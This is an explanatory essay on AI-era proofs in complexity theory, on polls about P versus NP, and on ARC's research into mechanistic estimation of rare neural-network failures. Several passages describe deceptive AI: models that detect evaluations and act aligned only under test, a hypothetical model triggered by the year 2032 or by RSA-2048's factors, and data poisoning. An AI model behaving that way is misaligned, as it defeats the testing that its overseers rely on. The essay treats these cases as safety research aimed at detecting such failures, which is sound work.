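Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP shows that any algebraic circuit (a sequence of additions and multiplications) for the permanent of an *n*-by-*n* table needs at least 2^(*c*(log *n*)^(4/3)) operations, for some constant *c* > 0. This grows faster than any polynomial in *n*, because *n*^*k* is only 2^(*k* log *n*), but it is still far below the exponential number of operations that the best known methods use. OpenAI also proved VP ≠ VNP.

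Naru News' *What is the VP ≠ VNP conjecture* (2026) points out that a stronger form of P ≠ NP is known to imply VP ≠ VNP, but no implication is known in the other direction. Roughly, the stronger form states that some problem in NP cannot be solved by polynomial-size circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates. VP ≠ VNP is therefore a confirmed consequence of the stronger form, and the rule for such consequences applies. A gambler who gave the stronger form 0.90 and VP ≠ VNP 0.96 should now give the stronger form about 0.94, or about 0.91 if they had given VP ≠ VNP 0.99. P ≠ NP itself is a weaker claim, and anyone who already gave it 0.97 can raise that credence only slightly.

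Gil (2026), in *What VP ≠ VNP Means (In 3 Minutes)*, draws the stronger conclusion that if P = NP, there must be some way to compute permanents with logical gates that is more efficient than using addition and multiplication. This does not follow from what is known, because computing permanents is as hard as counting the solutions to a problem in NP, and no one knows whether a fast way to find out if a solution exists would give a fast way to count them all. As far as anyone knows, P could equal NP while permanents remained hard for every type of program.

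The proof also does little to show how to prove P ≠ NP, since ordinary circuits may be much more powerful than algebraic ones. In *Computational Complexity*, Fortnow gives an example of the difference. A fast randomised test can tell whether an algebraic circuit of the relevant type always outputs 0, but answering the same question for a very simple circuit of AND and OR gates is as hard as any problem in NP.

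### Polls and published odds

Gasarch has run three polls on P versus NP, mostly among computer scientists. The table gives percentages from Gasarch, in *SIGACT News Complexity Theory Column 100*, except for the fifth column, which is calculated from the numbers of answers.

| Poll | P ≠ NP | P = NP | Other answers | P ≠ NP among those who took a side | Expected an answer before 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
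| 2002 | 61 | 9 | 30 | 87 | 62 |
| 2012 | 83 | 9 | 8 | 91 | 53 |
| 2019 | 88 | 12 | 0 | 88 | 66 |

*Noisy Deductive Reasoning* (2020) gives P ≠ NP as an example of mathematicians learning from experience, on the grounds that computer scientists now assign it a higher probability than their predecessors did several decades ago. The rise in the second column seems consistent with this, but the fifth column hardly changes. Almost all of the rise comes from the disappearance of answers such as "don't know", which Gasarch suspects is partly because the last poll used an online form that offered only set answers.

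A share of votes also differs from a credence, because someone who is 60 percent sure and someone who is 99.9 percent sure choose the same answer. In the 2019 poll, 99 percent of the people known to have thought seriously about the problem chose P ≠ NP, against 87 percent of the others. Ryan Williams, a prominent complexity theorist, published numerical credences, and *predicting when pnp is resolved* (2019) reports that he gave P ≠ NP only 80 percent. Fortnow thought the remaining 20 percent for P = NP was nearly 20 points too high. In a passage quoted on Stack Exchange, Williams says that his numbers are not rigorous and that the comparison between problems matters more.

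*How likely is P = NP?* (Cook, 1997) quotes a 1997 message in which the logician Martin Davis put the odds at 50-50. Davis was prepared to believe that no good algorithm exists for the hardest problems in NP, but he saw no reason to rule out a useless one that takes 10,000*n*^1000 steps, which would still count as polynomial. Neither Davis's estimate nor Williams's can be scored until the question is settled, but if someone proves P ≠ NP, Davis's squared error will be 0.25 and Williams's 0.04.

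In the 2002 poll, 17 of the 100 respondents wrongly expected an answer by the end of 2019.

Gasarch also asked people who believed P ≠ NP to imagine three respected theorists telling them that someone had settled the problem, but not which way. Of the 89 who answered, 72 stayed with P ≠ NP and 17 switched. Switching can be reasonable, because the news that a problem has been settled can itself be evidence about the answer. Suppose someone gives P ≠ NP a credence of 0.97, and thinks the chance of a proof this year is 1 in 100,000 if P ≠ NP but 1 in 1,000 if P = NP, because a single clever algorithm would be enough to prove P = NP. The news should then lower their credence in P ≠ NP to about 0.24.

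Betting markets would be unlikely to do better than polls on questions like this. A share that costs 97 cents and pays a dollar in fifty years earns about 0.06 percent a year. Few people would buy it even if they were certain to win, so its price would be a poor measure of anyone's credence. *predicting when pnp is resolved* notes that there is little data on the odds of problems other than P versus NP, despite much talk of betting.

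### Whether and when

Fortnow and Aaronson both believe that P ≠ NP. In the 2019 poll, Fortnow compared people who think P = NP to people who think Elvis is still alive. In *The Scientific Case for P≠NP*, Aaronson points out that researchers have shown tens of thousands of problems to be as hard as any in NP and have found fast algorithms for tens of thousands more. If P = NP, the two groups would be one, and any of the discoveries that link problems to each other could have revealed this, but none has.

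Aaronson thinks a proof is near, while Fortnow does not expect to live to see one. Fortnow argues in Computational Complexity that a proof has to rule out every efficient algorithm, including every possible setting of a neural network's weights, and he thinks theorists have no real understanding of why such networks work as well as they do. A reader replied that AI might soon do the equivalent of centuries of research in months, so Fortnow was in effect sure that hundreds of years of human research would not settle the question.

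Theorists have been poor at predicting dates, even when they were right about whether a conjecture was true. Gasarch recalls in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (2026) that in 2006 he expected a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture by 2011. In 2016 he expected one by 2026, which was correct. In January 2026 he thought it would take another 10 to 20 years, but the proof came about seven months later. Fortnow wrote in 2022 that AI was a long way from filling in the details of his informal proofs. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), he admits he failed to imagine that AI would find the proofs itself within five years. He has given up predicting what it will prove next, but still believes that P versus NP needs new techniques that AI won't find on its own.

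There is some evidence against that last belief. A well-known problem is to find the fewest colours needed to colour the plane so that no two points exactly one unit apart have the same colour. In 2018 Aubrey de Grey proved that four are not enough, using a network of 1,581 points. When OpenAI proved that five are not enough either, Gasarch assumed that its system had searched for a larger network, but the proof took an entirely different approach, as he explains in *Conjectures that I thought would not be proved in my lifetime....were* (Gasarch, 2026). Anthropic's proof of VP ≠ VNP likewise used almost no algebraic geometry, the main tool of a long-running research programme on the problem. Fortnow's forecast of the date deserves much less weight than his opinion that P ≠ NP, because the opinion rests on decades of evidence, while the forecast depends on how fast AI improves, which he has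 already misjudged once.

### A selected sample

The poor record of beliefs about computational difficulty in 2026 partly reflects which conjectures are easiest to settle. Fortnow noted in 2018 that one algorithm is enough to show that a problem is easier than people thought, while proving it hard means ruling out infinitely many algorithms. Suppose theorists believe 100 statements of the form "no fast method exists", and 90 of them are true. If researchers refute five of the 10 false statements and prove three of the 90 true ones, the theorists will appear to have been right in three of eight cases, or about 38 percent, although 90 percent of their beliefs are true.

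Famous conjectures are also an unrepresentative sample. Mathematicians usually refute a false conjecture with a small counterexample quickly, before anyone names it after its author, and an easy true one soon becomes an ordinary theorem. The conjectures that become famous have passed the easy checks and resisted many attempts at proof. Pólya's and Mertens's conjectures turned out to be false, and they are in the textbooks because their counterexamples are unusually large. The success rate of famous conjectures is therefore a poor guide to how often someone betting on a routine lemma or the output of a particular program will be right.

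To measure how often confident beliefs about unproved mathematics are right, researchers would need to take a large family of ordinary statements and record a credence for each one before a proof or computation settles it. They would also have to count the statements that stay open, since these may differ from the rest. A language model could take the same test, as long as the answers were not in its training data.

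## Why treat unseen cases as uncorrelated instead of extrapolating from a sample?

Pólya's conjecture holds up to 900 million but fails for some larger numbers, so extrapolating from the smaller ones would have given the wrong answer. Random sampling is a safer way to extrapolate. When there are too many cases to check, a statistician can estimate their average from the average of a random sample.

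ARC wants to avoid extrapolating from a sample when it studies a computation. Its working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour, and it calls estimates that follow this rule mechanistic. The rule also applies to parts of a system. For example, if two neurons in a network are active together on 100 random inputs, a mechanistic method must not assume that they are correlated in general.

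A mechanistic estimate has to come from the structure of the computation. According to ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025), this means finding the reason an average has its value, while sampling shows only that some reason exists. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". As a rough test, it asks whether a method avoids random sampling, but a mechanistic method may choose at random which cases to examine, as long as it draws no conclusions from them about the others.

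### A hundred ones in a row

Suppose a program maps *n*-bit inputs to numbers, and a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 0 for its average output over all 2^*n* inputs. An estimator then runs the program on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average is 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/2^*n*, because the 100 known outputs each contribute 1 and every other output still counts as 0. For *n* = 30, that is about 0.00000009.

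If the 100 inputs were random, the mechanistic estimate is almost certainly far too low. A program that outputs 1 on only 90 percent of its inputs would pass 100 random checks about three times in 100,000. A bounded gambler would take this into account. Suppose the gambler knows that every output is 1 or −1, assigns a probability of one in a million to the program always outputting 1, and otherwise expects the outputs to behave like coin tosses. After seeing 100 ones, the gambler should be almost certain that the program always outputs 1. The mechanistic estimate reflects only the structural arguments found so far, so it differs from the best guess of this gambler, who treated the outputs as correlated from the start.

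ARC's answer relies on the no-coincidence principle. If the program always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and an estimator given that explanation can return 1. Until the estimator has the explanation, the run of ones is a sign that the analysis has missed something. ARC accepts a poor estimate in the meantime because it expects an estimator that uses a system's structure to eventually do much better than sampling.

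### Counting prime factors up to a billion

ARC's main example uses the Liouville function, λ(*n*), which is +1 if *n* has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Repeated factors count separately, as in Pólya's conjecture, so λ(10) = +1 and λ(12) = −1. The task is to estimate the average of λ over the numbers from 1 to *N*.

The mechanistic method presumes that each value is equally likely to be +1 or −1, so its expected value is 0, and that the values are subjectively uncorrelated, so learning one does not change the estimate of any other. Before any computation, the estimate of the average is therefore 0. Evaluating λ at *m* numbers replaces *m* of the zeros with actual values and leaves the rest at 0, so the new estimate is the sum of the *m* values divided by *N*. A sampling estimate divides the same sum by *m*.

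ARC sets *N* at 2^30, but one billion is easier to check because published counts are available. Renner (2012) counts 493 numbers up to 1,000 with an even number of prime factors in *A212818*. The other 507 have an odd number, so the sum is −14. Up to one billion, 499,987,392 numbers have an even number of prime factors and 500,012,608 have an odd number, which Renner's companion list, *A212819* (2012), confirms. The sum up to one billion is therefore −25,216.

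| | Calculation | Average of λ | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic estimate | −14/1,000,000,000 | −0.000000014 | 0.000025 |
| Extrapolation | −14/1,000 | −0.014 | 0.014 |
| True value | −25,216/1,000,000,000 | −0.000025 | |

The error from extrapolation is about 550 times as large as the error of the mechanistic estimate. The first 1,000 numbers aren't a bad sample, since the typical error for a random sample of that size is even larger, at about 0.032. If the values of λ behave like coin tosses, the typical error of the mechanistic estimate is about 1/√*N*, or 0.000032, which is close to its actual error.

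Nearly all of this accuracy comes from the presumptions, because the 1,000 evaluations hardly improve on the initial estimate of 0. If the true average had been 0.01, the mechanistic estimate would have stayed near 0 until the method had evaluated a sizeable share of the billion numbers. A random sample of more than about 10,000 numbers would then have been more accurate.

### What the Riemann hypothesis settles

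ARC wrote that the mean-zero presumption is provable, and that the other presumption was unproved but would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge and Claude have since proved the hypothesis, and *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof a day after its release. Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports checks that also confirm the generalized hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function. However, these results do not show that the values of λ are independent.

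Let L(*N*) be the sum λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(*N*). OEIS's *A002819* notes that the prime number theorem, proved in 1896, is equivalent to the statement that L(*N*)/*N* approaches 0. This justifies the presumption of mean zero in the long run, but it doesn't show how quickly the average shrinks.

The Riemann hypothesis does, through an identity that appears in *Between the conjectures of Pólya and Turán* (2010):

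λ(1)/1^*s* + λ(2)/2^*s* + λ(3)/3^*s* + … = ζ(2*s*)/ζ(*s*).

The right-hand side generally becomes infinite where ζ(*s*) is 0, and a zero with real part *b* lets L(*N*) grow to roughly the size of *N*^*b*. The Riemann hypothesis puts the real part of every relevant zero at 1/2. It follows that for every ε above 0 there is a constant *C* such that, for every *N*,

|L(*N*)| ≤ *CN*^(1/2 + ε).

The sum of *N* coin tosses, scored as +1 or −1, is typically about √*N* in size, so the theorem implies that L(*N*) stays close to what coin tosses would give. When *N* is one billion, √*N* is about 31,623 and L(*N*) is −25,216.

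A small sum does not make the values independent. The sequence +1, −1, +1, −1, … always has a sum of 0 or 1, yet each value determines the next. The bound restricts only the total over all pairs, since

L(*N*)² = *N* + 2 × (the sum of λ(*i*)λ(*j*) over all pairs with *i* < *j*).

Up to one billion, there are about 5 × 10^17 pairs, and their average product is about −0.00000000036. Some pairs can still be strongly correlated if others cancel them out.

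Some pairs of values are perfectly correlated. Borwein, Ferguson and Mossinghoff, in *Sign changes in sums of the Liouville function*, define λ as completely multiplicative, meaning that λ(*ab*) = λ(*a*)λ(*b*). Since λ(2) = −1, λ(2*n*) is always the opposite of λ(*n*). ARC states that learning λ(991,332,184) = −1 should not change the estimate of any other value, but this value implies that λ is +1 at half that number. Strictly speaking, ARC's second presumption is therefore false for any gambler who knows this rule. This does little harm to the estimate, because the values of λ at the multiples of *n* up to *N* add up to λ(*n*) × L(*N*/*n*), and the presumption of mean zero again gives an estimate of 0 for that sum.

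Sarvadaman Chowla's 1965 conjecture is about whether *nearby* values are independent. It states that, for any fixed set of different shifts *h*₁, …, *h*ₖ, the average of λ(*n* + *h*₁) × … × λ(*n* + *h*ₖ) approaches 0 as *n* runs over more and more numbers. Nobody has derived this from the Riemann hypothesis. *Improved bounds for the Fourier uniformity conjecture* (April 2026) still called it "wide open" for two or more shifts. OpenAI has since proved the case of two shifts, as *Dynamical generalizations of the two-point Chowla conjecture* (Wang and Yi, 2026) reports. This implies that λ(*n*) and λ(*n* + 1) are uncorrelated in the long run.

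*Odd order cases of Chowla's averages over arbitrary rectangles* (Huo, Lian and Ouyang, 2026) still treated the statement for three or more shifts as a conjecture on 1 December 2026. It lists partial results, including Terence Tao and Joni Teräväinen's proof for odd numbers of shifts when each *n* counts with weight 1/*n*. The generalized Riemann hypothesis also helps with some weighted versions. *Logarithmic Chowla Correlations Across All Shift Scales* (Guo, 2026) had to assume that hypothesis for one bound on pairs, which now holds without it.

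ARC's estimate depends only on the unexamined values cancelling overall, so it does not require Chowla's conjecture. The Riemann hypothesis implies this cancellation for large *N* if the examined numbers are the first *m* or a random selection.

### Parts that cannot conspire

A sample can be misleading when the thing being sampled was selected for its results on that sample. Developers choose a neural network's weights this way, because its outputs score well, whereas nobody selected the prime factors of the first 1,000 numbers. Suppose a developer has a million programs, each of which passes any given test with probability 1/2 and without any pattern. There is about a 61 percent chance that at least one of them passes all of the first 20 tests. If the developer keeps that program and extrapolates, they will estimate a pass rate of 100 percent, but the program passes only about half the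 time on other inputs.

Fresh random tests would quickly expose that program. They are much less useful against a system that can distinguish a test from real use. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano writes that AI systems already detect when someone is evaluating them. A system with the goal of wide deployment would therefore act aligned in every evaluation. A trustworthy system would also pass, so extrapolating from the results would give the same estimate for both.

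ARC hopes to avoid this by breaking a system into "pieces that can't conspire against you". A single neuron is too simple to deceive anyone, but checking neurons one at a time would not be enough, because deception depends on how they interact. ARC therefore also wants the pieces to be independent of each other, and many of its methods express the final estimate as a combination of subjectively uncorrelated terms.

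Suppose an estimate of harm is the sum of a million terms, each equally likely to be +1 or −1. If the terms can be correlated, they might all be +1, for a total of a million. If every pair is uncorrelated, the chance that the total is at least 100,000 away from 0 is at most 1 in 10,000.

This protection is weaker for very rare events. Let *A* and *B* be fair coin tosses, scored as +1 or −1, and let *C* = *AB*. Every pair is uncorrelated, but all three are +1 a quarter of the time, twice as often as three independent tosses would be. Similarly, a million terms can all agree once in a million cases even though every pair is uncorrelated. To show that a disaster is rarer than that, ARC would also have to rule out connections within larger groups of terms.

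A more basic problem is that a capable system could contain a connection that the gambler cannot find within its computational budget. The argument that the parts cannot be coordinated therefore depends on someone finding the connections that matter.

### Who supplies a missing connection?

ARC concedes that its estimate for the Liouville function could have been terrible if the presumptions were wrong, but claims that giving the estimator a heuristic argument as advice would then correct the estimate.

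The Liouville function itself provides a small test of this claim. By Renner's counts, L(*N*) is negative at every power of ten from 100 to 10^21. Coin tosses would produce such a run less than once in 10,000 tries. Brent and van de Lune's *A note on Pólya's observation concerning Liouville's function* also proves that a certain weighted average of λ is negative. This negative bias arises because ζ(2*s*), in the identity with the zeta function, becomes infinite at *s* = 1/2, which adds a term of √*N*/ζ(1/2), or about −0.685√*N*, to L(*N*).

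With this advice, the estimate of L(*N*) at one billion changes from 0 to about −21,650, much closer to the true value of −25,216. The error in the average falls by a factor of seven, without evaluating λ at any number. The advice makes the estimate worse at ten million, where the true sum is −842 and the estimate changes from 0 to −2,165. But over the twenty powers of ten from 100 to 10^21, L(*N*)/√*N* averages −0.68, almost exactly the value given by the advice.

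No mathematician could write such advice by hand for a large neural network. ARC expects the explanation to be about as long as the network's list of weights and perhaps as hard to read. It wants another program to build the explanation during training, recording each piece of structure as it forms and taking roughly as long as the training itself.

Christiano describes this plan as two bets. The first is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation, which he thinks is very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than finding the phenomenon, and he puts the chance of this below 50 percent. He concedes that, for now, the only way to learn how often OpenAI's GPT-5.6 solves randomly generated maths problems is to run it and count.

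The estimator may also have to use advice it cannot verify. Suppose a developer searches through many random programs and keeps one whose average output is unusually high by chance. A program with access to the search can report the high average, but that average has no structural explanation and no short proof. ARC considers unverifiable advice acceptable because it would judge the advice-writing program by how accurate the resulting estimates are on average over many training runs. ARC thinks that requiring the estimator to verify the advice might multiply its running time by the size of the network, which would make it impractical. Without verification, the case against a hidden conspiracy depends on how reliable the advice-writing program is.

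### Sampling from nature

ARC does allow sampling to learn about the data a system receives. It reasons that nothing has optimised nature to look good to people, whereas training has optimised the network's weights to do so, and possibly to fool people. It makes an exception for data poisoning, in which someone plants misleading examples.

Suppose a system's inputs are measurements from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 and an unknown mean, which is in fact 0. An analysis of the weights shows that the system fails whenever the measurement is above 3, which happens about once in 740 cases. Someone who runs the system on 100 measurements will see no failures about 87 percent of the time, and will then estimate the failure rate as 0. A better method is to estimate the mean from the same 100 measurements and calculate how much of the curve lies above 3. This typically gives a failure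 rate between about 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 530. The calculation assumes that the data follow a bell curve even at the extremes, where 100 measurements provide almost no evidence.

Deciding what counts as a fact about the data can be hard. David Matolcsi's *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (2025), written after he left ARC, gives the example of a language model continuing "Barack" with "Obama". Nothing inside the model explains why a man of that name became famous, so any analysis has to accept the pairing as a brute fact about the training data. But if "the model behaves nicely when asked to" can also count as a brute fact, ARC is back to trusting test results. Matolcsi saw no clear way to decide which claims should count.

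Christiano replied in 2026 that ARC had changed its position. It had been willing to accept some logical facts without explanation, such as a queen in chess being worth nine pawns. It now aims to explain everything purely computational and to learn from samples only facts about data whose source is unknown, preferring simple ones. The link between "Barack" and "Obama" is simple and takes up a tiny part of a model. But "this model always behaves nicely" is about as complicated as the model itself, so a learning method that favours simple facts would not learn it.

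This makes the boundary clearer, but ARC has not yet tested it on a real network. Christiano says that separating facts about the data from facts about the computation still needs work. ARC plans to attempt this separation only after it can explain networks in settings such as chess, where the rules are known and no outside data is needed.

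## Can such estimates find a neural network's rare failures?

A failure can be too rare to appear in tests and still be almost certain to happen in use. Angell, Singhal and colleagues point out in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that when people query a model billions of times a day, even its rare worst behaviour will occur. At a billion queries a day, a model that fails on one query in a billion fails about once a day. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that freshly trained models often produce bad outputs frequently, and that later training makes these outputs improbable but does not eliminate them.

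A change in conditions can also make a rare failure common. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) imagines a model that behaves normally until it concludes that the year is 2032, and then does something completely different. Testers could show it forged newspapers dated 2032, but a capable model might notice inconsistencies and realize it was being tested. The failure would be extremely unlikely in every test before 2032 and close to certain afterwards.

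### Training against a failure nobody has seen

ARC starts from a simple plan for removing such failures. Developers build a catastrophe detector, such as a group of AI systems that investigates an output at length and returns 1 for a catastrophe and 0 otherwise. The detector may be far too slow to check every output in normal use, so developers use it during training. One program searches for a distribution of inputs on which the model causes as many catastrophes as possible, while training adjusts the model to cause as few as possible. Both steps require an estimate of how often the detector returns 1. If it does so once in 10^18 inputs, random sampling would take too many samples to show whether a change to the model has helped.

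Knowledge of how the model and the detector work can make the estimate much cheaper. In ARC's example, the detector returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. Each condition holds for one input in a million, and the three are independent, so the probability of a catastrophe is 10^−6 × 10^−6 × 10^−6 = 10^−18. Measuring it directly would take roughly 10^18 samples, but estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million. (These estimates would be crude, because a million samples contain only one expected success. With 100 million samples per condition, each estimate would typically be within 10 percent.)

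Hilton imagines an analysis of the 2032 model that finds three neurons, each responding to a different clue about the date, and shows that harm follows when all three are active. The estimator could then put the probability of harm at 10^−18 without finding an input that activates all three. But this depends on the three activations being independent. If the neurons were all responding to the same clue, the estimate would be too low by a factor of a trillion.

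The usual alternative is adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that cause bad behaviour and train the model on them. *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), says this might fail in cases of deceptive alignment, where a model behaves well only while it expects to be in training or under test. Some triggers may also be too hard for any search to find. For example, a model might misbehave only when it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a challenge to code-breakers. ARC wants to be able to train that behaviour away without knowing the factors.

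### The matching sampling principle

To be useful in training, such estimates should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. ARC conjectures that suitable advice always makes this possible, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Consider a network with weights θ whose input has two parts, a context *c* and a remainder *x*. For a chess program, *c* might be a position on the board and *x* the random choices in the rest of the game. Let *m*(*c*) and *v*(*c*) be the mean and variance of the network's output over random *x*.

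The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For every choice of weights θ there is a string of advice π, no longer than a fixed multiple of the length of θ, such that for every tolerance ε above 0:

- G takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network 1/ε² times;
- the average over *c* of (G(θ, π, *c*, ε) − *m*(*c*))² is at most ε² times the average over *c* of *v*(*c*);
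- G is mechanistic, so it never assumes that unexamined inputs resemble examined ones.

The limits on time and error are the same as for random sampling. For example, with ε = 0.01, a sampler runs the network 10,000 times, and its mean squared error is *v*(*c*)/10,000, which equals ε²*v*(*c*).

ARC's first version of the principle had no context, and it failed because the advice could contain the answer. If a network's average output is 0.42, the advice "0.42" is short, quick to read and accurate, but it explains nothing. In the revised version, the advice has to be ready before anyone draws the context at random. With contexts of 300 bits there are about 2 × 10^90 possible questions, far too many for a list of answers, so the advice has to describe how the network works. The error bound holds on average over contexts rather than for every context, because a context could itself be a complicated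 program that advice written beforehand could not explain.

In support of the principle, ARC argues that an average can differ from a simple guess for only two reasons: structure, which advice can describe, and chance, which the estimator can deal with by computing. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49 percent of inputs, where a simple argument predicts 50 percent. Detecting the difference by random sampling takes about 10,000 inputs. The difference might arise because two parts of the circuit use the same input bit. For example, "(*a* and *b*) and (*b* and *c*)" is true for 1/8 of inputs, but treating its two halves as independent gives 1/16. Advice that both halves use *b* can correct this error.

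Alternatively, only the first ten bits might affect the output, with 49 percent of their 1,024 combinations giving a 1. The advice then needs to include only the fact that the other ninety bits don't matter, and the estimator can check all 1,024 combinations. If it has time to check only 512, it assumes that half of the rest give a 1. Its typical squared error is then about a quarter of the error from 512 random samples. This improvement is modest, so ARC claims only to match sampling in general. It expects much larger gains for trained networks, because they contain a lot of structure.

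This form of the principle implies that good advice exists, but not that anyone can find it. The "train and explain" version also requires a way to find it. It treats training as a program that turns a random seed into weights. For every such program, there must be an explaining program that takes the same seed and writes the advice in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. The error is then bounded on average over seeds as well as contexts. If explaining takes as long as training, building a model takes twice as long, which ARC considers a small sacrifice for avoiding catastrophe.

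The explaining program can follow every step of training, and ARC believes this is necessary. Most cryptographers think any program can be scrambled so that an observer with limited computing time can learn nothing from its code except what it does with each input. If a network's weights were scrambled in this way, analysing the finished weights would be hopeless, but a record of how their structure formed would still be useful.

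### Cumulant propagation

ARC's main mechanistic method so far is cumulant propagation, which Christiano, Neyman and Xu proposed in 2022 as a candidate heuristic estimator. It calculates how the distribution of a network's activations changes from layer to layer, without running any inputs through the network.

The simplest networks it applies to are multilayer perceptrons. Each neuron multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds them up, and passes the sum through an activation function. The most common one, ReLU, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into 0. Cumulants are numbers that summarise a distribution. The first-order cumulants are the means, and the second-order cumulants are the variances and covariances. Cumulants of third and higher order are all 0 for a bell curve, and they measure how far the distribution is from one.

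A network with two inputs is enough to show the steps. Let *x*₁ and *x*₂ be independent draws from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The first layer computes

*z*₁ = *x*₁ and *z*₂ = 0.6*x*₁ + 0.8*x*₂, then *a*₁ = max(0, *z*₁) and *a*₂ = max(0, *z*₂).

The second layer outputs *y* = max(0, *a*₁ − *a*₂), and the task is to estimate the mean of *y*.

1. Both *z*₁ and *z*₂ have mean 0 and variance 1, and their covariance is 0.6.
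2. Replacing the negative half of such a bell curve with zeros gives a mean of 1/√(2π), or about 0.399, and a variance of 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341. These are the exact values for *a*₁ and *a*₂.
3. The covariance of *a*₁ and *a*₂ is approximately the covariance of *z*₁ and *z*₂ times the probability that each neuron is active, which gives 0.6 × ½ × ½ = 0.15.
4. The difference *a*₁ − *a*₂ therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.341 + 0.341 − 2 × 0.15 = 0.382.
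5. Treating this difference as a bell curve with standard deviation √0.382 = 0.618, the mean of *y* is about 0.618 × 0.399 = 0.247.

The true mean is 0.178. Treating *a*₁ and *a*₂ as independent would have given a variance of 0.682 in the last step and an estimate of 0.329, so tracking the covariance removes more than half of the error. Most of the remaining error comes from the last step. Both neurons output 0 on about 35 percent of inputs, so their difference is often exactly 0, which practically never happens with a bell curve. Higher-order cumulants can describe such departures from a bell curve. These departures are also smaller in wide networks, because each neuron adds up hundreds of terms.

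The method has to calculate each neuron's variance separately, as in step 2. The shortcut in step 3 would give *a*₁ a variance of 1 × ½ × ½ = 0.25 instead of 0.341. For two different neurons, the shortcut's error shrinks as the network gets wider because their covariance shrinks, but the error for a single neuron's variance stays the same size because the variance does.

### Wide random networks

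Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, tested the method on untrained multilayer perceptrons with random weights. The method uses a given network's weights to estimate its average output over random inputs. The tests covered widths from 4 to 256 neurons per layer, 2 to 12 hidden layers, and cumulants up to fourth order. Wu and colleagues ran about 17 billion random inputs to find the true averages.

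At width 256 with two hidden layers, the best versions had a squared error about 1,000 times lower than random sampling for the same number of arithmetic operations. With four hidden layers they were about 10 to 100 times better. With eight, they did worse than sampling once they tracked fourth-order cumulants. The method also performed poorly on narrow networks, where tracking more cumulants sometimes made the estimate worse. When Wu and colleagues removed the separate treatment of variances and a related correction, the error no longer shrank as the networks got wider.

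They also proved that the advantage grows with the width *n*. To reach an average squared error of about ε², random sampling needs time proportional to *n*²/ε², because it runs 1/ε² inputs at about *n*² operations each. Their fastest method needs time proportional to *n*/ε². The theorem concerns the average over random weights and assumes that the number of layers stays fixed as the width grows. It covers only polynomial activation functions, which excludes ReLU, though Wu and colleagues believe they could extend it. It also requires fairly high accuracy, with ε² at most a fixed multiple of 1/*n*², but ε must not shrink faster than some fixed power of 1/*n*. Nobody knows whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep networks. The error of cumulant propagation grows with depth, unlike that of sampling.

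For rare events, Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with a threshold that outputs 1 when its input is above 3 and 0 otherwise, so the average output is the probability of crossing the threshold. The method used about as much computing as 5,695 random samples. Its typical error was below 30 percent of the true probability for events with a probability of about one in 570,000, which is 100 times rarer than one in 5,695. It was more accurate than every rival method until the probability fell to about one in 57 million. Random sampling at those probabilities was less accurate than always guessing 0.

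This is direct evidence that weights can reveal a failure rate that tests would miss, though only for untrained networks. Wu and colleagues also used the estimates to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16 without running any inputs. This worked but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training. They suspect that the estimates became less reliable as the weights stopped being random. The comparison with sampling counts only arithmetic operations, and in their current code some minor operations take up most of the running time.

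### Small language models

ARC's approach has done less well on trained language models, which are a harder test. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Gabriel Wu and Hilton (2024) compared several methods on three small transformers, the type of network behind current language models. (Wilson Wu, who co-wrote the study of random networks, is a different person.) The transformers had one, two and four layers, and the inputs came from eight distributions. The stand-in for a catastrophe was a harmless event in which the model's top choice for the next token (a word or part of a word) was one the researchers had chosen.

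Wu and Hilton measured the true probabilities of tokens with about 4.3 billion runs of the model, then chose 256 tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method could run the model only 65,536 times, so a random sample of that size would contain, on average, less than one example of even the most common of these tokens.

Two of the methods used importance sampling, which searches for inputs that produce the token and then corrects for having searched. Suppose a token appears for one random input in a million, and a search finds a distribution in which triggering inputs are 1,000 times more common. Then 65,536 runs would produce the token about 66 times. Counting each of these as 1/1,000 of an occurrence gives the right probability of about one in a million. The hard part is finding triggering inputs of every kind, because an estimate based on one unusual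 kind would be unreliable.

Quadratic logit decomposition was the best of the methods that used the model's internal numbers. It runs ordinary inputs and records the numbers in the last hidden layer. It then splits each record into a part that affects the chosen token and a remainder, and combines every such part with every remainder. 65,536 records would give about 4.3 billion combinations, some of which may produce the token even if no actual input did. The method assumes that the two parts are independent.

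Importance sampling, which searches for bad inputs, gave the best results at this scale. The methods that used the model's internal numbers came second, and both types beat plain random sampling. Hilton notes that this is not a clean comparison between searching for inputs and looking inside the model, because the search also used information from inside the model to decide which tokens to change, and the other methods looked only at the last layer. Hilton still expects methods based on structure to be necessary in the worst case, where no search can find the trigger.

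Later work makes the ranking less certain. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, point out that Wu and Hilton adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities before scoring them. They did so because importance sampling often returned 0 for the rarest tokens, which would have received an infinite penalty under their score. Real testers could not make this adjustment, because they would not know the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu also found that quadratic logit decomposition tends to overestimate rare events. The method makes the two parts of each record uncorrelated, but they can still depend on each other.

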